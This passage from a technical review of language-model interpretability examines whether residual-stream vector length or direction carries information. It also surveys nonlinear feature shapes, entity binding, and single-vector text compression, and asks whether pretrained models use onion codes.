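Rescaling the stream has its harmful effect later, when a layer adds its output, because the same output turns a short stream further than a long one. A perpendicular output of length 5 turns a stream of length 20 by 14 degrees. If the stream has been shortened to 15, the same output turns it by 18 degrees, and if it has been lengthened to 25, by 11 degrees. The direction of the next layer's input is then off by 3 or 4 degrees, whereas a rotation with the same δ changes the direction by 14 degrees from the start. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes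 more generally that a layer can overwrite the stream only if its output is about as long as the stream itself. Rescaling the whole stream therefore changes the weight of its earlier content relative to what later layers add.

The agreement result goes the other way and is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that the rotation was chosen at random. In 1,024 coordinates, a random direction typically overlaps with any given feature's direction by about 0.03, so a displacement of 5 moves the vector only about 0.16 along that feature's direction. If the model stores grammatical number in a few directions, a random rotation will usually change the vector little along them. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that rotations aimed at known features might give different results.

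The agreement score can also stay high in a model that has almost stopped working. At δ = 10, rotation raises the loss to about 11.2, which is worse than giving equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens (10.8). Yet the model still gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability 77 per cent of the time. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, so damage that lowers both probabilities equally doesn't change the score.

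The five seeds vary the random changes but not the test sentences. The drop of 1.6 points is about three of the 200 pairs. The gap of nearly 19 points between rescaling and rotation is too large to be noise of that kind, but it comes from one grammatical construction in one small model.

To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja stored the attention layers' outputs from an unchanged run and inserted them into a changed one. This removed 28.4 per cent of the extra loss from rotation and 15.2 per cent from rescaling. Inserting stored normalization outputs instead removed 13.7 per cent of the extra loss from rotation and 29.9 per cent from rescaling. They infer that direction acts largely through attention and length partly through normalization.

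These routes overlap, however, because attention takes the output of normalization as its input. Restoring that output gives both the attention and MLP blocks in those layers clean inputs, so it should help at least as much as restoring attention alone, but for rotation it helped only about half as much. Each repair leaves roughly 70 per cent or more of the damage.

### What a probe can read from length

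Vardhan and Teja also trained probes to read a word's part of speech, where guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. Probes given the whole vector were right 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 per cent for those given only its direction and 29.7 per cent for those given only its length. At the three probed layers in or just after the perturbed range, the length-only probes scored 19 to 20 per cent, close to guessing.

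It is less clear how much a probe loses without access to length. In the paper's layer-by-layer results, probes score 87 to 94 per cent on the whole vector and 75 to 84 per cent on direction alone, an average gap of about 12 points instead of 0.7. Different probe settings might explain the discrepancy, but the paper does not discuss it.

The paper's explanation for the agreement result is that length records parse depth, the number of steps from a word up to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. The correlation between length and depth is 0.142, which is highly statistically significant because there are many words, but it accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance. Rescaling cut the correlation to 0.036, while rotation cut it only to 0.126. The design nearly guarantees this difference, since rescaling changes length at random and rotation preserves it, so the result does not show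 that the model uses length to track depth.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of whether length helps a probe. The study trained structural probes on GPT-2's residual stream with and without layer normalization. A structural probe is a learned linear map that places the words of a sentence so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. Its score is the share of the tree's connections that it recovers.

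Layer normalization affects this probe only by dividing each word's vector by its standard deviation. The standard deviation varies from word to word, so no fixed linear map can reproduce the division. The learned map can absorb the mean subtraction and the multiplication by the gains, because both are fixed linear operations. The shift cancels when the probe subtracts one word's vector from another's. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the division.

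Normalization had a tiny effect on the best score, which was 0.7755 without it and 0.7741 with it. Averaged over the network, normalization lowered the score by 0.005, and the difference exceeded 0.015 only in the deepest layers, where vector lengths grow sharply. Vigneaux and colleagues trained one probe at each point in the network, so differences this small may just be variation between training runs. Word-to-word differences in length therefore seem to add almost nothing to a linear reading of the tree. This result doesn't quite contradict a weak correlation between length and depth, but it makes length unlikely to be an important store of syntax in GPT-2.

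*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports the same pattern for other concepts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Linear probes on vectors rescaled to length 1 performed nearly as well as probes on the original vectors, while probes given only the length performed near chance. This was true even in Gemma, where lengths vary much more than in the other two families.

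### Results that did not carry over

Vardhan and Teja repeated parts of their study on other models. The table gives the ratio of rotation damage to rescaling damage at δ = 2, and the share of the extra loss that restoring attention removed.

| Model | Normalization | Loss ratio | Removed after rotation | Removed after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Layer normalization | 23.2 | 28.4% | 15.2% |
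| Pythia-1.4B | Layer normalization | 56.8 | 23.8% | 2.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | Layer normalization | 32.7 | 27.0% | 34.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | 0.2 | | |

In OPT-1.3B, the loss result holds but the attention result reverses, so the proposed link between direction and attention may be specific to Pythia. In TinyLlama, the loss result also reverses, and rescaling does about five times as much damage as rotation. An instruction-tuned version of OPT behaved like the original, so instruction tuning is unlikely to explain the reversal.

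Vardhan and Teja suspect that RMSNorm is the cause. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, since RMSNorm removes overall scale before the next layer, just as layer normalization does. TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in more than its normalization, and results from one model can't show which difference is responsible.

A fixed δ makes models hard to compare, because it is a larger relative change for a shorter vector, and the paper gives no vector lengths for TinyLlama. The same problem affects the higher ratio in Pythia-1.4B, which Vardhan and Teja tentatively read as a sign that larger models rely more on direction. In Pythia-410M the ratio rises steeply as δ shrinks, so if the larger model's vectors are longer, the same δ is a smaller relative change, which alone would raise the ratio.

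### Larger and newer models

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared direction and length in ten instruction-tuned models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda set aside the direction the output layer uses to score the predicted token and a few directions in which prompts differ most. Guda then edited the rest, which made up more than 99 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, in two ways at an early layer. One edit shuffled the coordinates and flipped their signs at random, which keeps the length but destroys the direction. The other edit halved the length and kept the direction.

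Scrambling was more disruptive than halving in all ten models. It changed the next-token probabilities by 2.846 nats on average, compared with 0.047 for halving. A nat is a unit of information, used here to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. When the models then wrote 64 tokens, 6.1 per cent of the texts were identical to the originals after scrambling, compared with 38.8 per cent after halving.

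Scrambling is a larger edit than halving. It leaves the vector roughly perpendicular to the original, which moves it about 1.41 times its original length, while halving moves it 0.5 times. More importantly, scrambling erases nearly everything in that part of the vector, while halving keeps every component in proportion, so a sixtyfold difference is not surprising. Halving still altered about 60 per cent of the texts in at least one place.

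Guda argues that vector length varies too little to carry much information. In seven models, the standard deviation of length across 40 prompts was 2 to 4 per cent of the mean. Guda measured vectors at the last token of short questions, so this result doesn't conflict with the wide variation in length that Gupta and colleagues found among tokens.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which both use RMSNorm. They took vectors from a model's written step-by-step reasoning on a question and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. For each question, they averaged the vectors that led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that did not.

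Turning the last vector of the direct prompt to point along the result raised Llama's accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent, and Qwen's from 52 to 86. The method needs the correct answers to sort the vectors, so it cannot solve new questions. The researchers then inserted the new vector at different lengths.

| Length, as a multiple of the original | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
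| 0.25 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 85% | 87% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 4 | 84% | 86% |

Varying the vector's length over an eightfold range made almost no difference, whereas turning it only a quarter of the way gave 54 and 56 per cent. Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute the drop at 0.25 to the inserted vector being too small to have its full effect. This fits the account of addition above. They changed the vector near the end of the network, where few layers remained to add anything, so rescaling in an early layer might matter more. Still, this result and Guda's, whose models include several from the Llama and Qwen families, suggest that RMSNorm alone does not explain the TinyLlama result.

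Length does carry some information, though. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that vectors in Qwen3 models are consistently longer when the model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly. Length also rises with the activity of reasoning-related features in a sparse autoencoder and with the entropy of the output. The link with entropy would be expected if Qwen3 has confidence neurons like those Stolfo and colleagues found in other models. But these are correlations, and a vector with more active features will usually be longer whether or not the model uses its length.

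Some researchers build networks in which a vector's length cannot influence what a layer computes. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), each layer works from the direction of the residual stream, and the network carries the length separately. This is meant to keep the stream's growth from unbalancing the influence of different layers. Guda cites related designs, which fix the length exactly or approximately, as training more efficiently than ordinary transformers. Their success suggests that a language model can work without letting the length vary freely.

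### How an onion code would appear in these tests

Rescaling a whole stream preserves the relative magnitudes in an onion code, so they would count as part of the vector's direction in all of the tests above. They remain available to a probe on vectors of length 1 but not to a probe on length alone.

If an onion code stores two tokens as a + 0.4b, where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1, swapping their order gives b + 0.4a, which has the same length but points 46 degrees away. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measured a similar change when a typing error replaced one letter of a word with its neighbour on the keyboard. The vector at that position turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average and kept nearly the same length. The paper takes this as evidence that direction carries the signal, but a change of order in an onion code would produce the same measurements.

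Rotation would also damage an onion code more than rescaling does. If nine different tokens are stored with γ = 0.4 in a vector of length 20 with 1,024 coordinates, the eighth token's component has a length of 0.030 and the ninth's 0.012. A random rotation with δ = 1, the smallest that Vardhan and Teja used, typically adds an error of 0.031 along any given token's direction. An error that size is enough to hide both tokens, while a rescaling with the same δ keeps the relative sizes of all nine components. The large loss ratios in Pythia therefore fit an onion code as well as they fit separate directions.

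The harm from rescaling in the agreement test and TinyLlama is no better evidence for an onion code, because rescaling would also harm a network with a separate direction for every feature if any of its layers erase old information by subtracting it. Rescaling would disrupt peeling in a pre-norm stream, since a three-token peel goes wrong when the stream is 19 per cent too long, and δ = 5 changes a typical Pythia vector by 25 per cent.

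A more informative edit would keep the vector's overall length fixed and change the ratio between two components. If a model stores a list as an onion code, raising b from 0.4 to 1 while lowering a from 1 to 0.4 should make the model recall b first. If each position has its own directions, b should stay in second place and only become stronger. None of these studies made such an edit.

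## Nonlinear and multi-item storage found in pretrained language models

Tests of length against direction treat a vector as a whole. Other studies of pretrained models examine the shape in which a model stores a feature, or how one vector stores several items. They report circles, curves, spirals and grids. None reports an onion code, but most did not test for one and several could not have detected it.

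### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that can't be represented with a single direction. Their definition excludes combinations of simpler features. Latitude and longitude don't count as one two-dimensional feature, because they can vary independently. A dog's breed doesn't count either if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

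The researchers took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped dictionary entries with similar directions, and rebuilt the models' vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score for how poorly a group splits into simpler features. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

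To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The seven days are 51.4 degrees apart, so the answer is 103 degrees further round the circle. Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

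A circle is a much milder exception to linearity than an onion code. A linear probe pointing toward Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, so with one such probe per day, picking the highest score identifies every day correctly. Yao and colleagues regard these circles as compatible with the linear representation hypothesis if a feature may have two dimensions. Engels and colleagues agree that the features they found are linear in this sense.

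The researchers also tested magnitude directly. Each group has another direction for intensity, which sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral, they placed the starting day at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the normal radius, and recorded the model's answer each time. The answers did not form rings, as they would have if distance encoded the day, so the researchers concluded that the angle encodes it.

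This is one of the few experiments on a pretrained model that varies size and direction separately within the space that holds a feature. But each prompt had only one starting day, so it could not show how Mistral would store a list of days. The wider search was for shapes in two dimensions, so it would probably also miss an onion code, which reuses a single direction for each token.

### A curved path for the character count

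Many texts break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing the part of the vector in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. A linear probe on the residual stream still accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, so a good linear fit does not show that a quantity is stored along one direction.

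A successful linear probe therefore does not show that a model stores a quantity along a line. This also applies to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), which reports that linear probes on Mistral-7B can recover the logarithm of a written number, explaining over 99.8 per cent of the variance on artificial prompts and 51 per cent on numbers in scientific papers.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve can work better than one direction of growing magnitude, partly because it gives better resolution. Placing 150 counts along one line requires either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Normalization makes this problem worse because it preserves only the vector's direction.

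Suppose the rest of the stream has length 1 and each character adds 0.1 along a perpendicular direction. The step from 1 to 2 characters then turns the vector by 5.6 degrees, but the step from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.026 degrees. If the same 150 counts were spaced evenly around a circle, neighboring counts would all be 2.4 degrees apart. A curve that twists through more dimensions can separate them further without making any vector longer.

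The second reason is that curves make it easier to compare the character count with the line width. An attention head scores two vectors by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. If the count and the width each lay along one direction, the score would be proportional to their product. A count of 40 would score 2,000 in a 50-character line and 4,000 in a 100-character line, although only the first line is nearly full. With two matching curves, the score is highest where the points line up. Some of Haiku's heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so their scores peak a few characters before the end of the line.

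Magnitude still matters. In the first layer, each important head writes its contribution almost along a single line, and only the sum of these contributions forms the curve. Gurnee and colleagues also treat the size of the vector's component in the six-dimensional space as the model's confidence in its count.

Their method would have revealed a count stored as magnitude, because one dimension would then have captured nearly all the variance. It does not test for an onion code, which stores several items at different sizes and survives normalization because normalization preserves their relative sizes. But an onion code also needs a wide range of sizes.

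### The survey's list of counterexamples

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the forms that researchers have reported for features without an ordinary linear code.

| Form | Model | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Onion | GRU | Position of a token |
| Circle | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B | Days and months |
| Spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Numbers in two-digit addition |
| Spiral | Llama 3 70B | Periodic table |
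| Centroid affinity | GPT-2 Large, the vision model DINOv2 | The token "an", handwritten digits |

The onion code is the only entry that stores a sequence by magnitude, and it comes from small networks trained on one task. The survey also lists relations for which researchers found no linear code in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such as the link between a company and its chief executive when the two names rarely appear together. The models may store these relations nonlinearly, but they may also not have learned them well.

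The list is weak evidence that onion codes are absent, because it includes only what researchers have looked for. The circles and spirals each represent one quantity, but an onion code is useful only when a vector has to hold several items.

### Entities, attributes and their order

Language models often have to track several items, such as the contents of each box in a text that puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that the model gives each box and its contents a shared abstract label that doesn't depend on the words. The vectors for "Z" and "coffee" both carry the first label, so the model can find the contents of Box Z by matching labels.

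In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a direction that carries such a label. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, followed by a question about one box, and analysed the vector for that box's name in the question. In the middle layers, the later a box came in the list, the further its vector lay along a single direction. They found the same pattern in Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia models.

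Moving the vector along this direction changed the answer. In one list, Box Z came first and contained the coffee. Adding one to six steps made the model answer stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. These matched the contents of the next six boxes except at the third step, where the correct answer was coat. Adding filler words before the list changed every token's position in the text, but hardly affected a box's place along the direction.

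This representation and an onion code both store order as a magnitude, but in different ways. If z is the vector for a box's name and u is the ordering direction, a box in place k has a vector of roughly z + ku, leaving out constants, whereas an onion code would give it γᵏz. With z + ku, adding the same fixed vector moves any box by one place, which is what the experiment found. In an onion code, each box would need its own edit, because its place would depend on the size of its own vector.

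The additive form works because each box has a separate vector. If a model added the vectors for three boxes, the sum would contain z + m + h and a total amount of u, with no record of which amount belonged to which box. An onion code keeps the order even after such a sum. Dai and colleagues looked only at the vector for the box in question, so their results show how the model represents one item's place, but not how it would store the whole list in one vector.

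*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended the method to short texts that give several facts about each person, such as their birthplace and current home. In Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, the vectors for the answers formed a grid, with the person's place in the text along one direction and the type of fact along another. Moving an answer's vector to the cell that matched the question raised that answer's score, and moving it to other cells lowered the score. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

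These clean orderings may not hold for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When a text contained 20 groups of items, position reliably determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20 per cent of the behaviour they examined, and many other answers came from groups near the right one.

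The models partly compensate with two other mechanisms. When a model has read "Ann loves pie" and is asked "Who loves pie?", it can use the word "pie" to find the right group, or use a pointer to "Ann" that it formed earlier. A simulation with all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. The weakness in the middle of the list does not resemble a single onion code, which would make each item harder to read than the one before.

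Some vectors in these models carry several items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe earlier evidence that the last item in a group collects information about the others, so one vector may have to identify two or three entities. At the end of the question, a single vector also carries the positional signal and the other two signals. They replaced whole vectors at that point, which shows what information a vector supplies but not whether direction or relative size separates its parts.

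*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes related work in which information about the entities' order forms at their tokens and then moves to the final token. The model needs only the relevant item's position in that order at the final token, and can retrieve the item itself by attention.

### A whole text in one input vector

An artificial experiment rules out this alternative. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a separate trainable vector in front of each text. They kept the language model's weights fixed and adjusted only the vector, by gradient descent, until the model predicted the text correctly. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a similar procedure.

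With one vector, Llama 3.1 8B could predict book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 per cent accuracy. For random words, where knowledge of English helps little, the limit was 792 tokens. The researchers also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. Dividing the number of bits for random words by the vector's width gives the load per coordinate, in bits.

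| Model | Width | Longest random text, in tokens | Bits removed | Bits per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 65 | 501 | 0.65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 139 | 1,108 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 316 | 2,265 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 792 | 4,541 | 1.11 |

The Llama loads are higher than those of the narrow GRUs (0.69 and 0.92). They are also about twice what a simple linear readout can recover from random vectors, and approach the 1.3 bits that the best step-by-step decoders recover. The limits for random vectors don't necessarily apply to trained ones, but the comparison suggests that the models decode these vectors nonlinearly, though not necessarily by peeling.

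A single onion code covering the whole text is practically impossible. With γ = 0.4, the 1,500th token would have a size of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁶. Even if each token were 0.9 times the size of the one before, the last would be about 10⁻⁶⁹ and would be lost in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. A vector could still contain many short onion codes in different sets of directions.

Kuratov and colleagues write that the nature of their vectors "remains largely unclear". Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) investigated further in *Progressive Cramming* and noticed that the original accuracy figures came from tests in which the model always saw the correct preceding tokens. In one such test, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 99.1 per cent of tokens correctly, and its few errors were concentrated in the first two tokens. When it had to continue from its own output, one early mistake ruined the rest, and it reproduced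 only 0.4 per cent.

Tarasov and colleagues fixed this by lengthening the text one token at a time and retraining the vector until the whole passage was correct. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens from its own output without a mistake.

Errors at the start of the text are weak evidence against an onion code, since the first token in such a code has the largest magnitude and should be the easiest to read. But the errors may also occur there because the model has no earlier tokens to help it choose the next one.

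Two vectors for the same text can also be very different. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same point but trained at different speeds, and got equally good vectors that were nearly perpendicular. If the model read each token along a fixed direction and at a fixed scale, both vectors would have to contain the same components, so the result is equally strong evidence against a simple onion code and a simple linear code. It does not rule out either, because the shared components could be small. If they made up 10 per cent of each vector's squared length and the rest were unrelated, the vectors would still be 84 degrees apart.

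Another experiment shows that small components matter. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 83 dimensions accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the vector's path as the text grew, but near-perfect reconstruction took substantially more. The errors again appeared mainly at the start of the text. An onion code also keeps essential information in small components, but dropping them should damage the end first.

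The model produces many different tokens from a vector that never changes. Each attention head takes the same value from that vector at every step, and only its weight varies. Later computation must combine these fixed values with the text produced so far to select the next token.

Blocking attention to the vector in the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction. Blocking it in any single late layer made little difference, even though the late layers attended to the vector most. Tarasov and colleagues also kept only the first layers of Qwen3 8B and briefly retrained the shortened model. The number of tokens it could reproduce increased with depth, from 119 with one layer to 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 for the full model. They suggest that successive layers unpack a code stored across the model's width.

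These vectors may be unlike anything a language model produces on its own. Placing one before a text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a sentence-completion test from 62 to 41 per cent, even though the original text was still in the input. So even finding an onion code in such a vector would show only that a pretrained model can read this kind of code, not that it normally produces it.

State-space models can do the same task. Kuratov and colleagues found that Mamba 1.4B could reproduce 512 tokens from one vector. Mamba updates its state at every step, so it could in principle remove each token after producing it, but the researchers did not test how it reads the vector.

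### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Nonlinear codes could also account for some of the variance that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet reconstructed at least 65 per cent of the variance in a middle layer, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Shi and colleagues, among others, call this remainder dark matter. It could also include rare linear features that the autoencoders have not learned and errors in the features they have learned.

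One way to narrow this down is to measure how much of the remainder a linear map can predict from the original vector. If an autoencoder has missed some features whose directions are perpendicular to all the others, a linear map can predict the remainder completely.

With an onion code, by contrast, a linear map can't predict the remainder well. Suppose a vector holds a + 0.4b + 0.16c, with the three tokens chosen at random from 30, and the autoencoder keeps only its two largest latents. The remainder is 0.16c. Each token has the same direction whether it came first or third, so a linear map would account for only 1 or 2 per cent of the remainder's variance.

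A high share of linearly predictable variance would therefore suggest that missing linear features make up most of the remainder. The model could still be using an onion code, because the code's later tokens can be too small to affect the total much. A low share would not be enough to show that the model uses an onion code, since an autoencoder's own errors can be nonlinear. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found that ten dictionary entries closely reproduced the curve for character counts but added slight kinks.

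A more specific test would use a list whose order is known. In the example, removing a and 0.4b leaves c as the strongest token, so a linear probe could read the third token from the remainder much better than from the original vector. If the model instead used separate directions for each position, the probe would not improve in this way. The test works best when no token occurs twice.

### Direct tests for an onion code

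A brief search of preprints found no study that applied the onion probe or onion edit of Csordás and colleagues to a pretrained language model, although one may exist. The closest experiments are the test of radius and angle in Mistral and the edits along the ordering direction in Llama 2. Both changed the representation of a single item.

The last token in a group of related entities would suit a direct test, because its vector may have to store two or three of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompts already vary which entities belong together and where each group appears. Researchers could use these prompts to change the relative sizes of two entities' components within that vector, then check whether the model confuses their places or only retrieves one more strongly than the other.
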